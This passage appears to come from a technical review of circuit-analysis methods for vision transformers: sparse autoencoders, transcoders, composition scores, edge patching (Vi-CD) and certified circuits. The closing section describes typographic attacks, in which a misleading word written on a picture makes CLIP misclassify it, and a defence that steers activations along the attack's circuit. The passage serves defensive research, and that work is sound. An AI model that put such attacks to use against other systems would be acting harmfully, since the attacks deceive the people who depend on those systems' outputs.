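The second reason would make the totals per input comparable, but anyone reading a single patch would still have to interpret 500 features. The penalty strength also affects the count. One SAE trained only on patches used 89 features per patch but explained just 72% of the variance.

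Choosing the smallest workable number of active features isn't safe either, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025) found that SAEs in language models mix features when too few are active as well as when too many are. The patch where a feature is strongest also may not show what caused it, because some features in vision transformers are not tied to one place in the image (*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, 2025).

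### Transcoders

An SAE describes a vector at one point in the network. With one SAE before an MLP and another after it, the MLP still lies between the two sets of features, and the link between any two of them depends on the image. A transcoder replaces the MLP instead. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict its output:

$$z = \text{TopK}(\hat{x}\,W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{MLP}(\hat{x}) \approx z\,W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

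A transcoder, like the MLP layer it replaces, has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, but it has more units and fewer are active. Its advantage is that connections between layers become products of weights again. Let $d_s$ be the output vector of feature $s$ in an early layer, and $e_t$ the input vector of feature $t$ in a later one. Ignoring LayerNorm, the first feature adds $z_s\, d_s e_t$ to the input of the second, where only the activation $z_s$ depends on the image. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced this separation into a fixed part and an input-dependent part to find circuits in language models.

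On a route through an attention head, the fixed part becomes $d_s W_V W_O e_t$, and the variable part includes the attention weight as well as $z_s$. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, notes that its circuits therefore hold only for a particular prompt.

Neurons in different MLPs also have fixed products of this kind, since $w_n$ can be multiplied by a later neuron's input weights. Transcoders are therefore worth training only if their features are easier to interpret than neurons or if fewer of them are active on each input. *Prisma*'s transcoders for CLIP are not very sparse. Eight of the eleven keep up to 1,024 features active per token, which is a third of the number of neurons in the MLP they replace.

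Sparser ones lose accuracy when they replace the whole stack. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues allowed 128 active features per token in CLIP ViT-B/32. They replaced more and more MLPs, counting back from the last layer, and let the errors build up. The original model classifies 80.4% of images correctly on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes:

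| MLPs replaced | CLS token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 80.8% | 80.7% |
| Last 5 | 80.5% | 80.0% |
| Last 9 | 80.4% | 76.5% |
| All 12 | 80.5% | 70.1% |

The middle column overstates how well the replacements work, because the other 49 tokens keep the original MLPs when only the CLS token's are replaced. The losses come from patch tokens in early layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict each MLP's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. These did no better when they replaced the MLPs for all tokens, at 68.9%.

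In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) used transcoders with 1,024 active features to study how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons. They traced each prediction backwards from feature to feature, weighting every connection by the earlier feature's activation times its effect on the later one. Colours and simple shapes dominated throughout, though objects became more prominent in deeper layers. For an icon of an angry face in flames, for example, features for fire and a face came before the prediction "angry". For icons that spelled out the word, the path went from simple visual features to text.

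Adding strong noise to the features that carried half of the traced flow cut the correct label's probability about sevenfold, while adding it to random features had almost no effect. The traced features therefore affect the prediction, but their labels are less certain. Ding and colleagues labelled each feature with concepts that a language model had listed for the icon and ruled out any concept absent from that icon. A feature active on the burning face could be labelled "fire" or "face" but never "siren", even if it responds to sirens elsewhere.

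*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders for language models and found that many features had nearly the same input and output vectors as single MLP neurons. In late layers, these features made up roughly half or more of all feature activations. The remaining features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's local behaviour poorly. Keeping only each layer's most active neurons and adding one learned linear map preserved the models' predictions better than the transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately.

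These language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of inputs, so the result may not hold for ViT-B. *Prisma*'s weights are public, and comparing each transcoder feature with the 3,072 neurons in its layer would test this with little compute. If ViT-B also has transcoder features that copy neurons, researchers could skip the transcoder for those features and work with second-order effects directly.

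### Replacing the residual stream

The most developed replacement model for vision transformers does not replace the MLPs. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream after each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Their circuits connect features in neighbouring layers, so each connection combines the effects of the attention heads and the MLP between them. They average each feature over all tokens, which keeps the circuits small but discards where in the image the feature was active.

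To find a circuit, they start from a class score $m$, measured relative to the average score of all classes. They select the $k$ most important features in the last layer, then the $k$ features in the layer before with the strongest connections to those, and so on back to the first layer. The importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u')$$

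where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. This estimates how much the score would change if $u$ returned to its usual value and acted only through $d$. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so Kim and colleagues corrected them with an existing method called LibraGrad.

They measured faithfulness as the share of the class score that survives when only the circuit is kept and every other feature is set to its median. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet images:

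| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Selected "neurons", corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The "neurons" in the last row appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't conflict with Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for MLP neurons. The circuits can also include error terms for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so part of a faithful circuit may have no interpretation.

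Kim and colleagues labelled about 6,600 features by hand, so the circuits are easy to follow. When the supervised ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple, features for green dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths in layer 9. Another circuit builds a curve detector from colour contrasts and lines, much as researchers had found in an older convolutional network. Neither circuit shows whether a head or an MLP made each step, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they capture heads and MLPs only indirectly, through gradients.

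The circuits can still help researchers find and remove misleading features. In ImageNet, freight cars often have graffiti on them, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature in layer 9. For each of seven classes, Kim and colleagues picked one misleading feature from a single image and removed it. The model became better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its average area under the curve on this task, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for a method that analyses all the training images of a class. Overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

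## Measuring from weights alone how components feed each other

Kim and colleagues' circuits link features in neighbouring layers but don't show which heads carry the information. The virtual weights between two heads partly show this, because their size depends on how much the directions the earlier head writes overlap with those the later head reads.

### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an earlier head can feed a later one:

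- In query composition, the earlier head's output changes a token's query, and so where the later head looks from that token.
- In key composition, the output changes a token's key, and so what the later head finds there.
- In value composition, the output changes what the later head copies from the token.

Suppose an early head marks a patch as part of a wing. Query composition might make that patch attend to the rest of the bird. Key composition would make other patches that attend to wings attend to this one too. Value composition would carry the mark to the CLS token through a later head that attends to the patch for any reason.

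Value composition joins two heads into something like a third. With the attention weights held fixed, the information that reaches token $i$ through both heads is

$$\sum_m \Big(\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij} A^{(1)}_{jm}\Big)\, \hat{x}_m\, W_{VO}^{(1)}\, W_{VO}^{(2)}$$

where (1) marks the earlier head, (2) marks the later one, and $W_{VO} = W_V W_O$. As in the earlier formula for virtual weights, this leaves LayerNorm's rescaling aside. The pair has its own attention pattern (the bracket) and its own value-output matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. ViT-B/16 has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and therefore 9,504 virtual heads of this kind. In a two-layer language model, removing the virtual heads' contributions had little effect, though Elhage and colleagues suspect that they matter more in larger models.

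### The composition score

To measure composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply the two heads' matrices and divide the norm of the product by the product of the norms:

$$C = \frac{\big\|W_{VO}^{(1)}\, B\big\|_F}{\big\|W_{VO}^{(1)}\big\|_F\, \|B\|_F}$$

For query composition, $B$ is the later head's query-key matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$. For key composition, $B$ is the transpose of that matrix, and for value composition, it is the later head's value-output matrix. The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

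Let the toy head be the later one. The only nonzero entries of its query-key matrix are 6 (row 1, column 2) and 1 (row 2, column 1), so its norm is $\sqrt{37}$. If an earlier head writes only on axis 1, its output picks out row 1 when it enters the query and column 1 when it enters the key:

| Earlier head writes on | Query score | Key score |
|---|---|---|
| Axis 1 | 6/√37 = 0.99 | 1/√37 = 0.16 |
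| Axis 2 | 1/√37 = 0.16 | 6/√37 = 0.99 |

A head that writes on axis 1 therefore mainly affects where the toy head attends, while a head that writes on axis 2 mainly affects what information the toy head reads there.

In their two-layer language model, Elhage and colleagues found strong key composition between a head that attends to the previous token and several induction heads. After correcting the norm calculation, they found that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked key-composition scores in another two-layer language model during training. Late in training, scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

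### What two unrelated heads would score

Random matrices don't score zero. Let $v_k$ be the earlier head's write directions, and let $r_l$ be the directions that the later matrix $B$ reads. Squaring the score and writing both matrices as sums of singular modes gives

$$C^2 = \sum_{k}\sum_{l} p_k\, q_l\, (v_k^\top r_l)^2, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_m \sigma_m^2}$$

with $q_l$ defined in the same way from the singular values of $B$. The squared score is thus a weighted average of squared cosines, since the weights $p_k q_l$ add up to 1. The squared coordinates of a unit vector in $d$ dimensions also add up to 1, so the squared cosine between two random directions averages $1/d$. The average squared score is then $1/d$ as well, and a typical score is about

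$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

The root-mean-square score of random pairs, about 0.036, doesn't depend on the singular values, but the spread does. If all 64 singular values of each matrix are equal, random pairs nearly always score between 0.035 and 0.037. If one singular value dominates in each matrix, the score is close to the absolute cosine between two directions, and about one random pair in 20 scores above 0.07. ViT-B/16 has 28,512 scores, three for each pair of heads in different layers, so a threshold of 0.07 could produce about 1,400 false alarms.

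Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shape. They found that most heads in their model scored well below this random level, as if training had kept their subspaces apart, so a low score such as 0.02 can also be informative. A stricter baseline would keep each head's singular values and randomise only its directions.

### When a few modes dominate

Two heads that share all 64 directions, with equal gain in every mode, score only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, even though they overlap as much as two heads can. Two heads that share a single direction can score close to 1 if that direction has nearly all the gain in both. The score can therefore be higher for one strong shared direction than for a broad channel of many weak ones.

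One remedy is to divide by the largest norm that the product could have, given the two sets of singular values:

$$C' = \frac{\big\|W_{VO}^{(1)}\, B\big\|_F}{\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sigma_k^{(1)}\sigma_k^{B}\big)^2}}$$

This version reaches 1 when the two matrices share their directions in the same order of strength, so the two heads with equal gains now score 1 instead of 0.125. However, the chance level now depends on the singular values. It is still about 0.036 when one mode dominates each matrix, but rises to $\sqrt{64/768} = 0.29$ when all the gains are equal, so scores for different pairs of heads need different baselines.

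Counting shared dimensions wouldn't solve the problem, because under a strict count, nearly every pair of heads could communicate. Learned matrices almost never have singular values of exactly zero, and two subspaces from a trained model are almost never exactly at right angles.

### Scoring one mode at a time

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on GPT-2 Small, a language model with the same width and number of heads as ViT-B/16. Earlier experiments had traced a circuit in this model for sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". "Duplicate" heads detect the repeated name, "inhibition" heads pass this information to "mover" heads, and the "mover" heads copy the other name.

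Heads known to work together in this circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore split the earlier head into its singular modes and scored each mode separately. A mode's own gain cancels, which leaves

$$C_k = \frac{\|v_k^\top B\|}{\|B\|_F}, \qquad C^2 = \sum_k p_k\, C_k^2$$

The second equation shows why the full score can miss a narrow channel. Suppose a head has 64 equally strong modes, one of which scores 0.3 while the others score at the chance level of 0.036. That one mode's score is more than eight times chance, but it raises the full score only to 0.052.

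In GPT-2 Small, one mode stood out in each inhibition head. In head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6), the leading mode's query score with mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's modes. The value scores between a duplicate head and the inhibition heads had two such outliers. The key scores between a previous-token head and an induction head had none, although key composition is the best-known example of composition in small models.

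The researchers then set the singular value of a single mode to zero, ran the model, and measured how much more mover head 9.9 attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring mode from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, though head 7.3 was an exception. In another test, they kept only one mode in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the modes with the highest composition scores. It fell to 0.04 when they kept the modes with the largest singular values, so at least here, those modes were not the ones that carried the signal.

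These tests started from a known circuit. A search for other modes that feed head 9.9 found four heads that earlier work had not linked to it, the strongest being head 8.3. Removing head 8.3's top mode changed the measured difference by less than 0.01. Adding that mode's write direction to the residual stream shifted the mover head's attention slightly in the expected direction on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. A high score can therefore identify a channel without showing what the channel does or when the model uses it.

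Splitting heads into modes also increases the number of comparisons. ViT-B/16 would have about 1.8 million mode scores. The highest of a head's 64 scores will exceed 0.036 even if all its directions are random, so a fair baseline for that score is the highest of 64 scores from random directions.

### The projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira take the opposite approach in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). Instead of isolating individual modes, they ignore the singular values and compare whole subspaces. If the columns of $U$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions a head can write, and those of $R$ are one for the directions a later head's queries can read, the projection kernel is

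$$\text{PK} = \|U^\top R\|_F^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{64}\sum_{l=1}^{64} (u_k^\top r_l)^2$$

This is the formula for the squared composition score without the weights. The kernel is 64 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. If both are spanned by coordinate axes, it equals the number of axes they share. For random subspaces in GPT-2 Small or ViT-B/16, the average is $64^2/768 = 5.3$.

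The kernel compares $W_O$ directly with $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$, so it also works with rotary position embeddings, for which Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key scores. It could therefore be applied to DINOv3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested several measures on GPT-2 Small. They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out the 36 heads with known roles. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Since a quarter of the 144 heads count as correct, a random ranking would score about 0.25:

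| Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |

The composition score is barely better than chance. The projection kernel performs best for queries and keys, but for values it performs clearly worse than linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general measures of matrix similarity. The projection kernel also had a higher average than the composition score in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B (0.251 against 0.190).

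The test is lenient because it counts heads instead of connections. Two heads from the circuit count as correct even if neither feeds the other. The kernel also misses some known connections, such as those from duplicate heads to the keys of an inhibition head. The composition score might do better on other circuits.

But without the singular values, the kernel doesn't measure how strongly a head reads each direction. In the toy head, queries and keys both read the plane spanned by axes 1 and 2. An earlier head that writes on axis 1 lies inside that plane, so the kernel gives the same result for queries and keys, whereas the composition score is 0.99 for queries and 0.16 for keys. Like any analysis of a single factor, the kernel also gives full weight to directions that the later head's queries read but its keys never match.

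### Directions that many heads share

A pair of heads can score highly without having a channel of its own, because when many heads write along one direction and many others read it, all their pairs score above chance. Yamagiwa and colleagues found something like this in GPT-2 Small, where head 4.7 had high kernel values with many earlier and later heads. That head attends mostly to the token it is writing to, so it writes a token's information back to the same position. The previous-token head 4.11 overlapped strongly with the keys of induction heads, as expected, but also with those of many other heads.

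Comparing each pair's score with the average scores for its two heads would help distinguish a specific connection from a general tendency to read or write common directions. The comparison should also account for depth, since a head in the second layer can receive input from only 12 earlier heads, while a head in the last layer can receive it from 132.

The shared directions may still carry useful information. In a vision transformer, many heads could read a patch's position from the same few directions. Subtracting the average would hide this, so the score is worth reporting both with and without the subtraction.

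### LayerNorm, real images and MLPs

Yamagiwa and colleagues report that folding LayerNorm into GPT-2's weights substantially changes the composition score, so scores from processed and unprocessed weights are not comparable. LayerNorm's division can't be folded in, so a product of weights describes a connection only up to a rescaling that depends on the input, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes.

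The Frobenius norm also weights all input directions equally. It is the root-mean-square length of a matrix's output when the inputs vary equally in every direction, but the vectors in a real model don't. A channel may therefore have a high score even if little passes through it on any image. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $\hat{x}^\top \hat{x}$ over the token vectors that the earlier head reads, replacing $W_{VO}^{(1)}$ with $\Sigma^{1/2} W_{VO}^{(1)}$ in the score would correct for this. The score would then no longer come from weights alone, and it would still ignore which tokens the head attends to.

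The scores also cover only the direct route between two heads. Four MLPs lie between a head in layer 3 and one in layer 7 of ViT-B/16, and each can transform the earlier head's output, for example by changing its direction, or write something that cancels it. Similar scores can measure how strongly a head feeds an MLP's input weights, or how strongly the MLP's output weights feed a later head. Multiplying the two scores would not give the strength of the whole route, because GELU makes different neurons active for different patches.

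### Do early heads gather neighbouring patches?

As of December 2026, no systematic study of composition scores in vision transformers appears to exist. Work on vision has mostly decomposed one head at a time, as Gentile and colleagues did with value-output matrices and Pan and colleagues with query-key matrices. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) calls circuit analysis of vision transformers less mature than that of language models, partly because the relevant computations are harder to identify in terms of meaningful units.

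A post on an online forum suggests a specific circuit to look for, a vision transformer counterpart to the induction circuit. In this hypothesis, an early head attends to the patches around a given patch, and a later head combines what the early head gathered into one token. For example, several patches showing green areas and diagonal lines might become a single token that represents a grasshopper's head, which an MLP could then recognise.

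The author supported the idea with attention maps from a ViT-B/32, which showed local attention in early layers and much broader attention from about layer 8 or 9. The author had not looked for the later head, but there is independent evidence for the early heads. *LevAttention* (2024) found that many heads in the first layers of a six-layer vision transformer give most of their attention to neighbouring patches and a small set of "important keys". Elhage and colleagues also cite earlier work that found many heads in vision models attending to fixed two-dimensional offsets, such as one patch to the left.

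The need for the later head is less clear. When a head attends to neighbouring patches, it already writes a weighted average of their values into the central token, and the MLP in the same layer can process the result. A single head mixes the neighbouring patches together, but several heads with different offsets can keep the left and right patches separate. Elhage and colleagues point out that a set of heads with fixed offsets can reproduce a convolution exactly.

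A later head could still extend the area through value composition. If one head gathers a 3 × 3 block of patches and a later one gathers a 3 × 3 block of the results, the final token contains information from a 5 × 5 block. Alternatively, the gathered information could change a patch's key, so that later heads attend to the patch based on its surroundings. This would be closer to an induction circuit, which depends on key composition. Either would fit the hypothesis, but scores for all three kinds of composition could help to tell them apart.

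### What a study of vision transformers would need

A study could first compare the scores of early heads that attend to neighbouring patches with those of other heads in the same layers. Without that comparison, a high score might only show that later layers read strongly from early ones. Running the analysis on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and initial weights, and repeating it on several trained copies would show which connections recur.

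Using Prisma's four-layer attention-only model for dSprites would remove the uncertainty about MLPs, but the result might not carry over to ViT-B/16, where MLPs could do much of the combining.

The same weights apply to the CLS token and the patches, but information passes from one head to another only where their attention patterns allow it. For key or value composition, the later head must attend to a token that the earlier head has written to. In the last layer of a classifier that reads only the CLS token, changes to the patches' queries have no effect on the class score, however high the query-composition scores are.

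The tests on GPT-2 Small were possible because researchers already knew from experiments which heads work together. That known circuit is the hardest thing to replace for vision transformers. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) notes that methods for finding circuits edge by edge had been developed and evaluated only on language models. Patching individual edges in a vision transformer would give an independent list of connections to check the scores against.

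## Causal tests of the connections between components

Composition scores come from weights alone, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the connection on real images. A researcher can test this by changing what passes along that one connection and letting the rest of the model run as usual.

### Cutting one edge

In an example graph of three components, A writes a number, B reads it and writes three times that number, and C adds the numbers from A and B to produce a class score. On a photograph of a zebra, A writes 2, so C receives 2 from A and 6 from B, and the score is 8. On a copy of the photograph with the zebra removed, A writes 0, so the score is 0.

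Ablating A changes what both B and C receive. Cutting an edge changes what only one of them receives, by replacing A's output on that edge with its value from the zebra-free copy:

| Change | C receives from A | C receives from B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut A → B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut A → C | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Ablation shows only that the score depends on A, while the two cuts show that three quarters of the effect passes through B. If A had written 2 on both images, cutting its edges would have changed nothing, however large the weights, because the edges would carry no information about the zebra.

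Effects don't always add up this way. Suppose C instead outputs 8 whenever it receives a signal from either A or B. Cutting only A → C or only B → C leaves the score at 8, while cutting both reduces it to 0.

Edge cutting comes from work on language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the general method, path patching, as an intervention on one path that leaves the rest of the network untouched. ACDC automates the search. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains, it repeatedly removes the edges with the smallest measured effect on the output. Because this takes many runs of the model, researchers also developed a shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass:

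$$\text{effect}(u \to v) \approx (\tilde{r}_u - r_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

Here $r_u$ and $\tilde{r}_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and altered inputs, $\text{in}_v$ is the receiver's input, and $m$ is the score. In the either-or example, a small change to one input has no effect, so the gradient is zero and EAP misses both edges. The EAP-IG variant averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and the score may still be changing at some of them.

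### Vi-CD

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues adapted ACDC to vision transformers. They call their method Vi-CD, for Visual Circuit Discovery.

The number of edges depends on what counts as a node, which can be a whole head or a single query, key or value (*APP*, 2025). A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 32,491 edges if every head has separate query, key and value inputs. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives this count for GPT-2 Small. In Vi-CD, the heads in a layer share one attention-input node but have separate outputs, so ViT-B has 2,041 edges.

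Żukowska and colleagues estimate that the reduction is by a factor of about the number of heads, which is 12 here. The reduction is about 16-fold compared with separate query, key and value inputs, but only about 6-fold compared with one input per head, because the edges into MLPs and class scores remain.

The method also needs a second version of each image. In a sentence, researchers can swap one name for another, but an object in a photograph covers many patches. Vi-CD uses a dataset called ForAug, whose makers cut the labelled object out of ImageNet pictures and had an inpainting model fill the hole with plausible background. The search for a class circuit then takes four steps:

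1. Collect 128 images of the class that the model classifies correctly, along with their inpainted copies.
2. Run the model on the copies and store every component's output.
3. Replace what one edge carries with the stored output, and measure how much the logit of the class changes.
4. If the change is below a threshold, keep the replacement for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore the edge. Then move on to the next one.

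At any point in the search, a component $v$ receives

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v \text{ in circuit}} r_u \;+ \sum_{u \to v \text{ cut}} \tilde{r}_u$$

The first sum must use $u$'s output from the partly patched run. The paper's formula instead uses $u$'s output on the original image, but if components always sent that fixed value, only edges leading directly to the class scores could affect the result.

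The researchers set the threshold separately for each class and model, aiming to retain more than 80% of performance. They measured faithfulness as accuracy on images of the class when only the circuit's edges carried information from the original image.

### Circuits for ImageNet classes

On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits reached near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. At similar accuracy, they were roughly ten times sparser than circuits from EAP-IG, the best of the gradient methods. Plain EAP did hardly better than removing edges at random. The pattern was the same on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. All the methods searched the same simplified graph.

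Noisy gradients may explain part of the gap. Correcting them made Kim and colleagues' feature circuits considerably more faithful, and the EAP baselines used uncorrected gradients. Vi-CD is also much slower, since it has to patch every edge at least once.

The accuracy measure also misses false positives, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A zebra circuit that answered "zebra" to every image would score 100%. Anani and colleagues use a similar measure on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, where their class circuits score 95% and the full model scores 78%. A circuit can score higher than the full model because it doesn't have to recognise other classes. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes in OpenCLIP and testing the result on images of both. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training.

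Circuits were compared using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlapped more with the one for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench (a fish). The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. Related classes also look alike, so the shared edges may carry shapes and textures rather than a category such as "dog".

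### How much the circuits vary

When the researchers repeated the search for the same class with a different sample of 128 images, the circuits had Jaccard similarities of only 0.6 to 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with a similarity of 0.6 share 150 edges, so a quarter of each is missing from the other. Two random sets of 200 edges would have a much lower similarity, about 0.05.

In 20 runs of Vi-CD per class, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs. Edges from attention heads to later attention layers and MLPs were the least stable, and most appeared in fewer than half the runs. These include the head-to-head connections that composition scores are meant to predict, so a single run would be a poor reference for checking those scores. How often each edge appears across many runs would be a better one.

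Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, with several overlapping circuits that can do the same job. The either-or example shows how this could happen. A sequential search removes whichever of the two edges it tests first, and then must keep the other. But even without redundancy, an edge whose effect is close to the threshold will be kept in some samples and removed in others. Similarity rose steadily as the number of images grew from 8 to 128, so sampling noise probably explains some of the variation. Cutting the edges that differ between two runs, first separately and then together, would help distinguish the two explanations.

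*Certified Circuits* deals with instability by leaving out the components that cause it. The method deletes each image from the sample with probability $p$, runs an existing search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, with a margin for sampling error. Anani and colleagues prove that its decisions to keep or exclude components then stay the same under up to

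$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the sample, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image. Their main vision experiments use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of the 50 images per class, whereas a fresh sample could replace all 50. With 1,000 images per class, they could certify up to 59 changes on ResNet-101 and still beat the uncertified circuits.

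The benefits for vision transformers are small so far. On ResNet-101, certification raised circuit accuracy from 83% to 95% while halving the size, but on ViT-B/16 the best accuracy changed by at most about two points. The ViT circuits also consist of MLP output channels, so they don't show which components are connected. Certification has worked on edges in GPT-2 Small, where it cut the share of edges needed to complete a sentence with the right name from 30% to 13% with no loss of accuracy. Applying it to Vi-CD would be a natural next step, though running its edge-by-edge patching search 1,000 times would take a lot of compute.

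### What the edges and image pairs hide

An edge in Vi-CD runs from a component to a whole attention layer. If the sender is a head, the edge corresponds to 36 composition scores: a query, a key and a value score for each of the 12 receiving heads. A circuit could contain the edge because the sender changes where one head attends, or because it changes what another head copies. Vi-CD would return only a single yes or no for the edge, even if the sender were the toy head, whose query and key scores differed sharply.

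Vi-CD also treats an edge as the same connection at every patch. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a finer method for language models, which estimates the effect of patching a head's query, key or value separately at each token position. In a vision transformer, this method could show whether an edge carries information from the object's patches to the CLS token or only between neighbouring patches. Running it only on the few hundred edges that Vi-CD keeps would reduce the computation.

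The choice of image pairs also affects the result. Inpainting leaves the background in place, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value on both images, and the search removes it. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But a model may recognise freight cars partly by the rails beneath them, and the circuit won't show this.

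The circuit carries the effect of the object's presence to the class scores, but this tenth of the model doesn't recognise the image alone, because the edges outside it still carry the background. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found the same dependence on the rest of the model in language models, where small changes in how researchers ablated the rest strongly affected a circuit's faithfulness score. Replacing the background while keeping the object would give Vi-CD a second set of circuits and reveal some of the edges that inpainting misses.

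### Steering CLIP away from written words

In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to a picture and CLIP classifies the picture by the word. For example, it labels a cat with "Goose" written on it as a goose. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit behind this by treating the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the altered copy. They did this for 13 words that often made OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 misclassify pictures, such as "espresso" and "orange".

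They then used the circuit to suppress the attack. For each component in it, they averaged the difference between its normalised outputs with and without text, which gives a direction $v_p$ for each patch $p$. When the model runs on a new image, the component's output $h_p$ becomes

$$h_p - \alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{h_p \cdot v_p}{\|v_p\|^2}\right) v_p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes everything that points along the text direction. The table shows results before and after steering, where attack success is the share of images that the model classifies as the written word:

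| Text used in the attack | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the steering strength that cut attack success by 90%. At that strength, accuracy on clean images fell by 1.2 points for large text and 7.2 points in the bezel setting. These losses are the finding, since the 90% drop was the basis for choosing the strength. The clean images contain no text, so the loss must come from steering directions that also remove other information. The researchers' suggestion that bezel text disrupts images more therefore does not explain it.

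The unsteered figures also look wrong. In a separate appendix test, the word "consomme" fooled the model on 20% of images as large text, 56% as small text and 41% in a bezel. In the detailed steering results, its unsteered success rate is about 19% in all three settings, and other words show the same pattern. The steering tests may therefore have used large text throughout and varied only the circuits and directions. If so, the results show that the defences transfer to large text, but they don't measure protection against the other two attacks.

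Steering random sets of edges of the same size reduced accuracy about as much as steering the circuit, but suppressed the attack far less. Steering edges from outside the circuit sometimes made the attack more successful. The choice of edges mattered less on RoCOCO, a benchmark that inserts words for dangerous things into captions and checks whether CLIP wrongly matches the altered captions to harmless images. Steering along the circuits for three kinds of gun reduced these errors from 11.7% to about 5%, while steering random edges reduced them to about 9%, roughly 40% of the improvement.

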